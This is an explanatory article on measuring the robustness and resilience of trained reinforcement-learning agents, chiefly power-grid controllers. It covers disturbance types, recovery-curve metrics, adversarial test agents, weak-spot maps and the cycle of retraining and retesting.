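# Using robustness and resilience tests to find weaknesses in trained agents and guide retraining

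## What it means to test an agent, locate its weaknesses and retrain it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Examples include controllers for power grids, walking robots, game-playing programs and language models that operate software tools. Developers usually train agents in conditions more predictable than those of real use, where sensors fail, motors wear out and opponents make unexpected moves. Robustness and resilience tests deliberately simulate these problems. A tester disturbs the agent and records how much performance it loses and how well it recovers.

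The resulting score can help a buyer choose between two agents. It can also be the first step in repairing an agent. The tester works out where and why the agent fails, the developer trains it further on those failures, and someone checks the result. It is uncertain whether repeated testing and retraining makes an agent robust in general or only against the tests its developers happened to use.

### An agent that runs a power grid

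Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested agents that manage congestion in a simulated power grid, meaning that they keep transmission lines from carrying more power than the lines can bear. The simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps.

The *state* is the true condition of the whole grid at one step. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives, such as measured power flows and demand. The agent then chooses an *action*, which might be to switch a connection at a substation to reroute power or to change how much a generator produces. After each step it receives a *reward*, a number the designer defines to be high when the grid runs well and low when lines overload. An *episode* is one run of the simulation, from a starting state to a fixed end or an earlier blackout. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based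 on its observation.

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error. The training program runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, the average of the total reward over everything that chance can vary:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

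The average in this formula explains much of what goes wrong later. A situation that rarely comes up in training contributes almost nothing to the average, so a policy can handle it badly and still have an excellent return.

The same terms extend to language-model agents. The observation is text, such as a user's request or a tool's output; the action is a message or a tool call; and an episode is one attempt at a task.

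### Where a disturbance can enter

A *disturbance* is any change to the agent's observations, its actions, its environment or the agents around it. Many authors call this a "perturbation". *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) surveys disturbances to single agents and to agents with opponents. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does the same for teams of agents. The examples below follow those in these two papers.

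| Where it enters | Natural example | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Heat in a sensor adds random error to its readings | An attacker alters the camera image that a self-driving car receives |
| Actions | A motor delivers less force than the policy ordered | An attacker replaces some actions with those that the agent rates worst |
| Environment | The real robot is heavier than the simulated one | A tester tries many obstacle layouts and keeps the most harmful |
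| Other agents | One robot in a team loses its radio link and acts at random | An opponent trains solely to beat this particular agent |

The boundaries are a little blurred. An opponent in a game cannot edit what the other player's sensors report, but it can move in ways that produce observations the other player handles badly. A disturbance to observations, by contrast, does not change the world itself. Tjhay and colleagues use only this kind of disturbance. Their *perturbation agents*, programs that choose and apply disturbances during a test, change the input to the grid controller but not the simulated grid, so any harm comes from what the controller does with the false reading.

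Natural disturbances arise without anyone intending harm, and testers commonly imitate them with random noise. Adversarial disturbances come from a person or program searching for the change that does the most harm. The difference matters even when both are equally small, because random errors in a hundred readings partly cancel out, whereas an adversary can push all hundred in the direction that misleads the policy.

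Li and colleagues find that direction in two ways. The greedy method uses the policy's own network to compute, at each step, the small change in observation that most alters the policy's choice of action. The learned method uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy to pick the disturbances that do the most damage over a whole episode. Both methods limit how much they can disturb the agent. In the tests that disturb the actions of a whole team, for example, each agent follows its own policy with weight 0.9 and the disturbing policy with weight 0.1.

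This line of work grew out of research on image classifiers, which showed that a tiny, well-chosen change to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, trace its extension to reinforcement learning to 2017 reports by Behzadan and Munir and by Huang and colleagues. Behzadan and Munir's attacker did not need access to the target's internals. It trained a substitute network, computed harmful observations against it, and used them on the target. This can work because inputs that fool one network often fool another.

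Many methods meant for natural disturbances use an adversary as a stand-in because, as Xu and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance which disturbances will occur. Natural disturbances are not chosen to cause the worst case, though, so some adversarial failures may be too unlikely to matter.

### Robustness and resilience

*Robustness* is how much performance the agent keeps during a disturbance. *Resilience* is how far and how fast it recovers after a disturbance has degraded its performance. Li and colleagues use a city's power grid as an example. A robust grid runs steadily through everyday sensor noise and small swings in demand. An earthquake may black out whole districts whatever the controller does, and resilience is then how well the grid returns to normal operation.

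They turn each property into an expected return. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average from state $s$ onward when nothing disturbs it, and $V^{\pi}_{u}(s)$ for the same quantity when a disturbance $u$ is present. For robustness, the disturbance acts throughout the episode, which begins in an ordinary starting state $s_0$:

$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[V^{\pi}_{u}(s_0)\big]$$

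For resilience, the disturbance has already done its work and stopped, leaving the system in a disturbed state $s_u$:

$$J_{\text{res}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[V^{\pi}(s_u)\big]$$

Both averages run over the disturbances under test and the possible starting states, each weighted by its probability. In the first formula $u$ affects every step, while in the second it only determines where the agent starts, and the agent then acts undisturbed.

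Two simulated drone tasks from the same study show that an agent can have one property without the other. In one task, each of two drones had to fly to its own goal while small, deliberately misleading errors corrupted its observations. The drones were not robust: they got to roughly the right places but could not hold position, because the errors kept pushing them away. They were resilient, though, since they reached their goals without trouble once the errors stopped.

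In the other task, two drones shared a goal, and the disturbance added more and larger obstacles. The drones got through with minor collisions, so they were fairly robust. The resilience test then removed the extra obstacles and started the drones from the state the disturbance had left them in, which was close to the goal and closer than their usual starting points. One drone accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and afterwards neither could settle. Li and colleagues attribute this to the policy failing to distinguish between situations that look alike but need different responses.

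Across all 18 tasks in the study, robustness and resilience correlate only weakly when disturbances are severe, which is stronger evidence than the two drone tasks alone. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) similarly reports that success rate alone does not capture the resilience of agents built on language models.

The formulas have two limits. In the experiments, the resilience test begins wherever the disturbance has pushed the agent, so a fragile agent tends to face a harder test than a sturdy one. To compare recovery alone, a tester should start both agents from the same disturbed states. Both formulas also average over disturbances. If an agent scores 100 under 99 disturbances and 0 under one, its average is 99 and its worst case is 0. Someone looking for rare disasters will care more about the worst case. Xu and colleagues use it to define robust reinforcement learning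 as finding the policy whose lowest return over all permitted disturbances is as high as possible.

Behzadan and Hsu define resilience and robustness differently. They call resilience the smallest number of disturbances that causes the greatest possible loss, and robustness the greatest loss that a fixed number of disturbances can cause. They measured both on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, with a top score of 500. An agent trained with the DQN algorithm reached the greatest possible loss after about 7 disturbances on average, and one trained with A2C after about 8.7. With only five disturbances allowed, the DQN agent lost 462.5 points and the A2C agent 224. Neither quantity accounts for recovery, so both measure robustness under the definitions above.

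Pullum (2022), in *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, found that this confusion is widespread. Her search, completed by October 2020, returned 16,015 results, which she narrowed to 248 papers, with 169 on robustness, 76 on stability and only 3 on resilience. She reports "little agreement on the definitions", with several papers using stability and robustness interchangeably. Li and colleagues make much the same complaint about resilience three years later. Anyone comparing two published robustness scores therefore has to check what each one measures.

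European law now uses these terms too. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It does not specify how to measure robustness or resilience, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods. Tjhay and colleagues offer their grid tests as a response to this gap, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions. Article 15 also accepts backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, so a provider may be able to meet part of the requirement without changing the agent's policy.

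The article does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. One reason was that technical standards were late. The standard on accuracy and robustness is still a draft, according to the project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

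### From a score to a repaired agent

Using a measurement to improve an agent takes a cycle of five steps, because even a well-defined measurement does not change the agent by itself. The following example, with an invented grid agent, shows how each step uses the output of the previous one.

1. Measure. The tester runs the agent undisturbed, then under each kind of disturbance, and compares the returns. Suppose sudden demand costs the agent little and wrong line readings cost it a lot. The next step receives this list of losses and starts with the largest.

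2. Search. An average loss does not identify the cases behind it, so the tester now looks for individual blackouts caused by wrong readings. A *fuzzer* can help, a program that generates many test situations, often by altering earlier ones. So can an *adversary*, a perturbation agent or opponent that someone has trained or optimised to make the agent fail. The search yields, say, 200 blackouts, each with its starting state and disturbance on record so that others can replay it.

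3. Locate. The tester sorts the failures by cause. In 150 of the 200, the meter on one line between two regions reads too low, and the agent sends more power down a line that is already nearly full. Failures that share a cause form a *failure mode*. The nearly full line is a *weak spot*, a situation in which a small disturbance often changes what the agent does or makes it fail. The developer receives a description of the fault and the cases that exhibit it.

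4. Retrain. The developer trains the existing policy further on those cases, perhaps mixed with ordinary operation so that the agent keeps its old skills. This produces a repaired agent and a record of every case that went into the repair. Without the record, nobody can later put together a fair test.

5. Retest. The tester replays the old failures and also checks ordinary operation, looking for *regressions*, cases that the original agent passed and the repaired agent fails. *Held-out tests* follow, whose cases played no part in finding the failures or in retraining. A *fresh adversary*, trained against the repaired agent, then looks for new failures. The results serve as the measurements for the next round.

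A mistake early in the cycle carries through to the end. Perhaps the agent always runs that line too close to its limit, and the meter was never the real problem. Retraining on false meter readings might then prevent all 150 blackouts but leave the agent just as vulnerable when a neighbouring line fails.

### When the repair fits the test

The main difficulty with this approach is that retraining can usually raise a policy's return on the developer's cases in more than one way. The grid agent might learn to keep a safety margin on the line between the regions, which would help against bad readings, demand spikes and equipment failures. Or it might learn to discount one meter's readings over one range of values. Both versions pass when the tester replays the 150 blackouts, so the tester can't tell from the score on those cases which one the agent has learned.

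Earlier work gives good reason to expect the narrower kind of repair. In 2019, Behzadan and Hsu described it as well known that adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs disturbed by an attack, protects against the type of attack used in training but leaves the model open to other types. Li and colleagues also found that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not generally carry over to another.

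A retrained agent can beat the old adversary without being more robust in general. That adversary learned to exploit the original agent's habits, and almost any change in those habits may make it fail. A new adversary trained against the retrained agent is a harder test, though whether it finds a weakness also depends on how long and how well it searches.

A narrow repair can still be useful. If that one meter does misread every winter, an agent that copes with the error is a better agent. Xu and colleagues also describe a trade-off between performance in ordinary conditions and performance in the worst case, so an agent with wider protection may be needlessly cautious on a normal day. The value of a narrow repair depends largely on where the disturbances come from, because an attacker will look for another weakness after the developer fixes the first one, while a meter fault won't change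 in response to the repair.

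## Measure what a disturbance costs and how well the agent recovers

A developer who plans to retrain an agent needs to know more than how much reward it lost to a disturbance. Tjhay and colleagues run a trained grid agent with and without disturbances and compare the two runs on several quantities, some measuring the loss during the disturbance and others the recovery. In simplified notation, a prime marks the disturbed run, so $R$ is the total reward without the disturbance and $R'$ is the total with it.

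### The cost while the disturbance lasts

The most direct measure is lost reward:

$$\Delta R = R' - R$$

A fall from 1,000 to 850 gives −150. This number is the closest to what a grid operator cares about, but on a quiet day, when no line is close to its limit, it can be near zero even if the agent makes poor choices.

Counting changed actions brings those choices to light. Because the perturbation agents alter only the reading, a tester can give the policy both the true and the false reading at the same step and compare its answers:

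$$C = \frac{1000}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \mathbf{1}[a'_t \neq a_t]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the policy picks from the true reading, and $a'_t$ is the action it picks from the disturbed reading. The bracket equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. $T'$ is the number of steps the disturbed run lasted. Tjhay and colleagues scale their counts to 1,000 steps because episodes differ in length.

A count treats every change alike. Lowering a generator's output by 22 megawatts instead of 20 is one change, and so is disconnecting the wrong line. The similarity of the changed action to the original separates the two cases:

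$$S = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} \mathrm{sim}(a_t, a'_t)$$

$D$ is the set of steps at which the action changed, and sim is a score of how alike two actions are. For actions that set many switches at once, sim can simply be the share of switches that both actions set to the same position. Forty changed actions with a similarity of 0.95 suggest small variations on a sound plan, while three with a similarity of 0.1 suggest serious errors at three steps, which a developer would want to replay first.

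The number of steps survived, $T'$, is a separate measure that can distinguish agents that lose the same amount of reward. For example, two agents might each lose 30% of their reward, one by earning 70% of its usual reward per step for the whole episode, and the other by earning its usual reward until it blacks out the grid 70% of the way through.

The last robustness measure is reward per action taken, $R'/A'$, where $A'$ is the number of times the agent intervened. An agent given false readings might survive every step and lose no reward by switching equipment three times as often, but its reward per action would fall to a third. An agent that stops intervening looks very efficient until the blackout, so the ratio is meaningful only alongside the number of steps survived.

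### The fall and the recovery

Totals hide the order of events, and recovery is a matter of order. Tjhay and colleagues therefore plot reward over time for both runs and measure the shape of the gap between the curves. Write $g_k = r_k - r'_k$ for the gap at point $k$, which may be a step or an episode. The area between the curves, by the trapezoidal rule, is

$$A = \sum_{k=k_0}^{k_1-1} \frac{g_k + g_{k+1}}{2}$$

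where $k_0$ and $k_1$ are the first and last points of the comparison. If $k_{\text{low}}$ is the point with the lowest disturbed reward and $k_{\text{best}}$ the first point after it at which reward reaches its best recovered level, the other measures of the curve are

$$\text{fall time} = k_{\text{low}} - k_0, \qquad \text{recovery time} = k_{\text{best}} - k_{\text{low}}, \qquad \text{depth} = g_{k_{\text{low}}}$$

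Take an agent that earns 100 per episode undisturbed, with a disturbance that shows its effect from episode 3.

| Episode | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed reward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Disturbed reward | 70 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Gap | 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Reward is lowest in episode 4, so the fall takes 1 episode and the depth is 50. It first reaches its best recovered level, 95, in episode 7, so the recovery takes 3 episodes. The area is 40 + 45 + 30 + 12.5 + 5 = 132.5.

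None of these numbers can replace the others. An agent that steadily lost 26.5 per episode over the same period would also have an area of 132.5, without ever collapsing. Recovery time is the easiest to misread. If the agent had climbed from 50 to 55 in one episode and stayed there, its recovery time would be 1, which looks better than 3. Because the agent in the table never gets back to 100, every further episode adds 5 to the area, so areas are comparable only over windows of the same length.

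Reward can also recover while the system stays damaged. For example, an agent may restore power flows by splitting several substations, which leaves the grid with fewer ways to reroute power when the next line fails. To detect this kind of damage, Tjhay and colleagues measure how similar the system's state is to its state in the undisturbed run. Low similarity is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove harm, since a grid usually has more than one good configuration.

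Engineers used such curves long before anyone applied them to trained agents. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts the usual measures into magnitude, duration, integral and rate. The grid measures cover the first three, and the rates can be calculated from them. The agent in the table, for example, loses 20 points per episode as its performance falls and regains 15 per episode as it recovers.

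These measurements depend on where the analyst marks the start of the fall. If the comparison starts at episode 2, the last normal one, the fall takes 2 episodes instead of 1 and the area rises to 147.5. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) point out in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* that drawing boundaries by hand makes the results depend on the analyst. They trained classifiers on simulated failures in wireless networks to label each point of a curve as normal, falling or recovering. On new network runs, the best models' overall resilience measures were off by less than 1% on average. On simulated airport delays, which were not in the training data, the error was between 1.65% and 9.56%. Automatic labels make the measurement repeatable, but they still follow the boundary rule used in the training data.

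*Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) also notes that one curve describes only one event, and that judging a system's general capacity to cope takes several. Measuring each curve and then averaging the measurements is better than averaging the curves first. If one run drops by 50 in episode 4 and another drops by 50 in episode 6, the averaged curve has two dips of 25, which neither run had.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a test for robot arms, starts from failure states and measures how often the robot still completes the task. It also reports the relative loss of ability after a failure, which is near 0 if the robot does about as well as before and near 1 if it can hardly do anything. Both numbers are necessary. A robot that drops from 90% success to 45% loses half its ability, but it still recovers more often than one that drops from 40% to 36%, which loses only a tenth.

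*Recoverability Has a Law* (2026), which studies agents that use software tools, compares the agent with the best possible recovery policy facing the same faults, rather than with an undisturbed run. It subtracts that policy's expected loss from the agent's. This is fairer to the agent, because after some faults no policy could get back to normal, and retraining can't reduce that part of the loss. But for most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible recovery policy.

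### Letting an adversary find the cost

All the measures so far take the disturbance as given. Behzadan and Hsu instead train an adversary and measure how much damage it can do within a budget and how many disturbances it needs to do the greatest damage. They call the damage *adversarial regret* and define it as the undisturbed return minus the disturbed return, so a loss is positive here.

The adversary is itself a reinforcement learning agent. At each step it sees the state and the action that the tested agent is about to take, and it either does nothing or forces the action that the tested agent's own value estimates rank lowest. Its total reward for an episode is

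$$(R_{\max} - R') - c\,N$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, $N$ is the number of disturbances and $c$ is the cost of each one, set to 1. The adversary thus learns to do as much harm as it can with few interventions. To measure damage within a budget, Behzadan and Hsu raise the price once the adversary has used up its allowance. With a budget of five, every disturbance after the fifth costs 5 points.

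Their pole-balancing results depend heavily on the disturbance budget. With ten disturbances allowed, the three agents looked alike. With five, the DQN agent lost 462.5 points, the PPO2 agent 268.2 and the A2C agent 224. The agent earns one point per step it keeps the pole up, and the greatest regret was 492 out of 500, so the worst an adversary can do is bring the pole down in about eight steps. Against the DQN agent, the adversary forced about seven actions in an episode of roughly nine steps. When an adversary controls almost every action, the loss mostly reflects how fast a pole can fall, so only the smaller budget leaves the policy enough control to affect the result.

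The figures for five disturbances have their own weakness, because the adversary is penalized for exceeding its budget but not prevented from doing so. Against the DQN agent, two more disturbances would add a 10-point penalty but gain the adversary about 29 points, so a perfect adversary would exceed the budget. Behzadan and Hsu also took these figures from the adversaries' training runs. The gap between 462.5 and 224 is large enough to suggest a real difference between the agents, but the exact values are less reliable.

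The adversary can force any action with certainty, which makes the agent look weaker than it would against a realistic attacker. But the adversary may not learn the best strategy during training, as Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge, which makes the agent look stronger than it is.

### Choices that change the verdict

How a tester summarises the same test data can change which agent ranks first. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested five agents against 432 adversaries that distorted their observations. The agent that ranked first by both mean and median failed catastrophically against some of the adversaries, while a lower-ranked agent never did.

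The undisturbed score is also a poor guide to how well an agent withstands disturbances. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an agent trained with WocaR-RL had the highest undisturbed return, 5,666, but dropped to −89 under the strongest attack. An agent trained with Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, scored 4,781 undisturbed and 4,111 under the strongest attack.

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of the adversaries, so it falls between the overall average and the worst case. The agent from the earlier example had 99 scores of 100 and one 0. Its five worst scores are the 0 and four 100s, so its CVaR at 5% is 80.

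The choice of $\alpha$ can change which method ranks higher. On a walking robot, Advis beat an older method, SA-Reg, when $\alpha$ was 2% or less and lost to it above that. A small $\alpha$ suits a system that is likely to face a determined attacker, while a large one suits a system that mostly faces moderate disturbances.

A worst-case score can hide failures if it averages over episodes. Andam and colleagues identify the most harmful adversary, but they score each adversary by the interquartile mean of 1,000 episodes, which drops the lowest and highest quarters. An agent could fall over in a fifth of its episodes without lowering this score. A developer looking for rare failures should keep the results of individual episodes.

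A measured worst case is also only the worst that testers found. In the same study, the settings that produced the strongest adversaries mostly differed between agents. One walking agent's return was still 4,701 against the most harmful of 600 adversaries of one type, but fell to 1,624 against another 432 of a different type. Testers who stopped after the first 600 would have overstated its worst-case return almost threefold. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200 adversaries in total.

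The size of the disturbance budget matters just as much, for both natural and adversarial disturbances. Disturbances compound over an episode, so a fixed strength tends to be either too destructive or too weak, as Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) observe of adversarial training in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In a test, either extreme makes all agents look the same.

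In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) measure return at five disturbance strengths from 0 to 0.05. They take the area under that curve and divide it by the undisturbed value, so a score of 1 means no loss. On a spacecraft-landing task, an agent trained with the SAC algorithm scored 0.967 under a one-step attack and a DQN agent scored 0.793. Under an attack that refines its disturbance over ten steps, DQN did better, scoring 0.848 to SAC's 0.590.

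The same budget may allow disturbances of different sizes. For the DQN agent, a budget of 0.05 lets the adversary shift each of the eight readings by up to 0.05. For the SAC agent, it caps the combined size of all eight shifts, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The DQN agent's adversary can therefore make a disturbance up to about 2.8 times as large, so it is hard to say which agent is more robust.

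Dividing by the undisturbed score can also mislead. A third agent on the landing task, trained with PPO, had ratios between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, as if disturbances improved it. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because the agent was poor to begin with and small disturbances sometimes helped by accident. On a driving task, their PPO agent had a ratio of exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence, as would a policy that ignored its observations. A tester should report the undisturbed return next to any ratio.

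The meaning of a recovery curve depends on whether the agent adapts during the test. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) freezes the trained agent before optimising a new adversary against it, so the result describes one fixed policy. If the agent in the table above were frozen, with no memory from one episode to the next, its climb from 50 to 95 couldn't come from learning, so either the disturbance weakened or the later episodes were easier. A frozen policy can still react to damage within an episode, so the tester has to look for recovery across the steps of each episode. If the agent keeps learning, the climb may show real adaptation, but the test cases have become training cases and can no longer serve as a held-out test.

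Episodes that end early distort nearly every measure. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps undisturbed, and under disturbance earns the same until a blackout at step 600. The lost area between the two reward curves is 0 if the tester compares them only while both exist, and 400 if the tester counts the missing steps as zero reward. Counting them as zero is better in this case, since a blacked-out grid delivers nothing. But if every step carries a penalty, ending early spares the agent further penalties, so a quick collapse can look like an improvement. Converting counts to rates per 1,000 steps helps, but it also makes a short, disastrous episode look comparable to a long one, so testers should always report the steps survived beside the rates.

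### Why one combined score cannot direct a repair

Merging this many measures into one score has drawbacks, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper reports an overall score for agents built on 15 language models. Its robustness score is the average of three ratios, each equal to accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1. The three disturbances are tool failures, changes to the format of the data and tools, and rewordings of the user's instructions.

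An agent with ratios of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 averages 0.8, the same as an agent with 0.8 on all three. The first needs training only on reworded instructions, while the second may have a more general fault, such as giving up when anything looks unfamiliar. A developer who saw only the average couldn't tell which training cases to choose.

A combined score is also a poor way to check whether retraining worked. Retraining might raise the first agent's ratio for reworded instructions from 0.4 to 0.9 but lower its ratio for tool failures from 1.0 to 0.7. The average would rise from 0.8 to about 0.87, hiding the decline on tool failures. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average well. They advise users to examine the individual metrics. *Measuring the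 Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that separate metrics reveal weaknesses that a mean or median obscures, and *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* separates a household robot's recovery cost from the amount of stress it can bear.

Scoring each kind of disturbance separately narrows the search, but a ratio of 0.4 for reworded instructions identifies only the kind of disturbance that causes trouble. The developer still has to find the failed episodes and, in each one, the first step where the agent acted differently than it would have without the disturbance.

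## Choose the disturbances: a power-grid agent tested in three ways

Testers can't try every disturbance, so the weaknesses they find depend largely on which disturbances they choose. Tjhay and colleagues tested the same grid agent with three different perturbation agents and got very different results from each.

The grid agent was already trained when the study began. It managed a simulated network with 14 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and consumers connect, in 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. None of the three perturbation agents changes the simulated grid itself, so failures are easier to trace than in a test that also breaks equipment.

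### How the three perturbation agents work

The random agent imitates faulty sensors and lost data. It removes randomly chosen readings or replaces them with wrong values, and the policy chooses its action from the altered data. The random agent chooses readings without regard to whether the grid is under strain, so many of the errors occur at quiet moments, when a poor action does little harm.

The gradient agent, like the greedy method of Li and colleagues, looks for a small change that will push the policy towards a different action, but it does so without using the policy's network. It estimates the change from queries, feeding the policy slightly different observations and recording how its output responds. In the textbook version of the method, $f(o)$ is a number expressing how strongly the policy prefers its current action given observation $o$. The attacker raises and lowers one reading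 at a time by a small amount $h$ and estimates the slope:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(o + h\,e_i) - f(o - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ stands for a change to reading $i$ alone. The attacker lowers readings with a positive slope, because higher values strengthen the preference, and raises readings with a negative slope. It estimates every slope first, then shifts all the readings at once. Tjhay and colleagues cap the changes at 10%, so a line carrying 80 megawatts could appear to carry anything from 72 to 88. The textbook version needs two queries per reading, or 800 queries per step for a policy with 400 readings. Faster variants estimate many slopes together.

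The learned adversary, like the one in the pole-balancing tests, is a reinforcement learning agent that chooses when and how to disturb its target. Unlike the gradient agent, it can account for delayed effects. Suppose a false reading in the afternoon leads the grid agent to split a substation, which causes a blackout only when demand peaks two hours later. A method that looks only for an immediate change of action has no basis for choosing that moment over any other, but an adversary that trains on whole episodes can learn that the false reading leads to the blackout.

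Unlike the random agent, which works on any policy straight away, the learned adversary must first be trained against the agent under test, and the tactics it finds may be specific to that agent.

### Three tests, two verdicts

| Perturbation agent | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Total reward and steps survived, relative to the undisturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.1 to 33.7 | Mostly above 90% |
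| Gradient | 1.7 | Mostly above 90% |
| Learned | 53.4 | Below 30% |

Under the learned adversary, all three measures that the study expresses relative to the undisturbed run fell below 30%. A tester who had used only the random and gradient agents would have judged the controller fairly robust.

The number of changed actions does not explain the difference. The learned adversary changed actions at about 1.6 times the rate of the most disruptive random test, but its episodes were much shorter. For every 1,000 steps the agent would normally have survived, the learned adversary changed at most about 16 actions, assuming the agent survived less than 30% of its usual time. The most disruptive random test changed about 30, assuming 90% survival. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the learned adversary did far more damage with fewer changed actions per episode, probably because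 of which actions it changed and when.

The size of the disturbances may also have mattered. A missing reading is a much larger change than 10%, which could be why random errors altered the agent's actions more often than a method designed to alter them. The gradient agent's low figure is therefore weak evidence that the policy can withstand deliberate attacks, because a 10% change may rarely be enough to change the policy's action. To separate the effects of timing and size, a tester could replay the learned adversary's disturbances at random times. If the grid agent then survived, timing would be the main cause of the collapse, but if it still failed, the disturbances would be too large for it at almost any time.

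Even the good results need careful interpretation. An average survival of 90% could mean that every episode ended about three days early or that one in ten collapsed at the start, which are different problems for a grid operator. Thirty-five episodes are also too few to rule out rare blackouts, because an agent that blacks out in 8% of episodes has about a one in twenty chance of completing all 35 without a failure.

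*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) also found that random measurement errors do little harm. It tested a controller that relieves overloads and voltage problems by cutting back solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps. The tests used the layout of a real German neighbourhood grid with simulated future demand, and the controller received measurements from only a tenth of the connection points. With accurate data, it reduced the total size of the overloads and voltage problems by 98.9%, and noise hardly changed this.

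The same controller had more trouble with a wrong model of the grid. Hoppe and colleagues trained a version on a simulation in which each line's electrical properties differed from the true values by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 5%, and then ran it on the original grid. It still removed most of the violations but did worse than the version trained on an accurate model. Outdated records of cables and lines can cause this kind of error. All three of Tjhay and colleagues' tests disturb only the observations, so they would miss it.

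### Mapping the weak spots

The relative measures establish that the learned adversary can defeat the agent, but not which inputs are responsible. For that, Tjhay and colleagues calculate for each input how often the agent's action changes when that input is significantly disturbed:

$$W_i = \frac{\sum_t d_{i,t}\,\mathbf{1}[a'_t \neq a_t]}{\sum_t d_{i,t}}$$

Here $d_{i,t}$ is 1 if the disturbance to input $i$ at step $t$ is large enough to count as significant, and 0 otherwise. The actions $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are again the policy's choices from the true and the disturbed observation. If a meter reading was significantly wrong in 200 steps and the action changed in 30 of them, that input's value is 0.15. The values for all the inputs form a map of the agent's weak spots.

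The map highlighted power lines and the load (power demand) at substation 9. The agent's sensitivity to line readings is expected, because its job is to prevent overloaded lines. A policy that ignored those readings would look robust on the map but couldn't do that job. The load at substation 9 is more interesting because a developer can ask why so much depends on a single demand figure. Demand there may really determine the right action, or it may have coincided with congestion in the training data, leading the policy to use it as a shortcut. The map cannot distinguish these explanations.

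A high value also doesn't show that the input itself caused the change. If a perturbation agent usually corrupts a load and a neighbouring line in the same step, both inputs will get the same high value even if the policy reacts only to the line. Timing can also mislead, because an adversary that tends to act when the grid is under stress will disturb its most frequent targets just when the policy is close to switching actions anyway. The remedy is to go back to the recorded steps and disturb one input at a time, keeping the others at their true values. Printing the number of disturbed steps next to each value would also help, because 2 changes out of 4 and 200 out of 400 both give 0.5.

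### A changed action may do no harm

The map counts changed actions, but a changed action is not necessarily worse. Two ways of rerouting power can relieve the same line equally well. A needless switch may have no effect, and the agent can often undo a mistake a few steps later. Sometimes the change is an improvement, since the agent's original choice was not necessarily the best. The random tests support this, with only modest losses of reward at up to 33.7 changed actions per 1,000 steps.

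A simulator makes it possible to measure the harm directly. The tester returns to the true state $s_t$ at the step where the action changed, and runs the simulation forward twice, once from the original action and once from the changed one. In both runs the agent receives true readings from then on. The harm is the difference in expected return:

$$H_t = Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_t, a'_t)$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted reward that the agent collects on average if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy undisturbed. A positive value means the changed action did harm, zero means it made no difference, and a negative value means the false reading helped. A developer could then rank inputs by the average harm that follows when they are wrong, rather than by how often the action changes. The two lists may differ a lot. An input that alters the action in 2% of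 cases and blacks out the grid each time deserves attention before one that alters it in 40% of cases to no effect.

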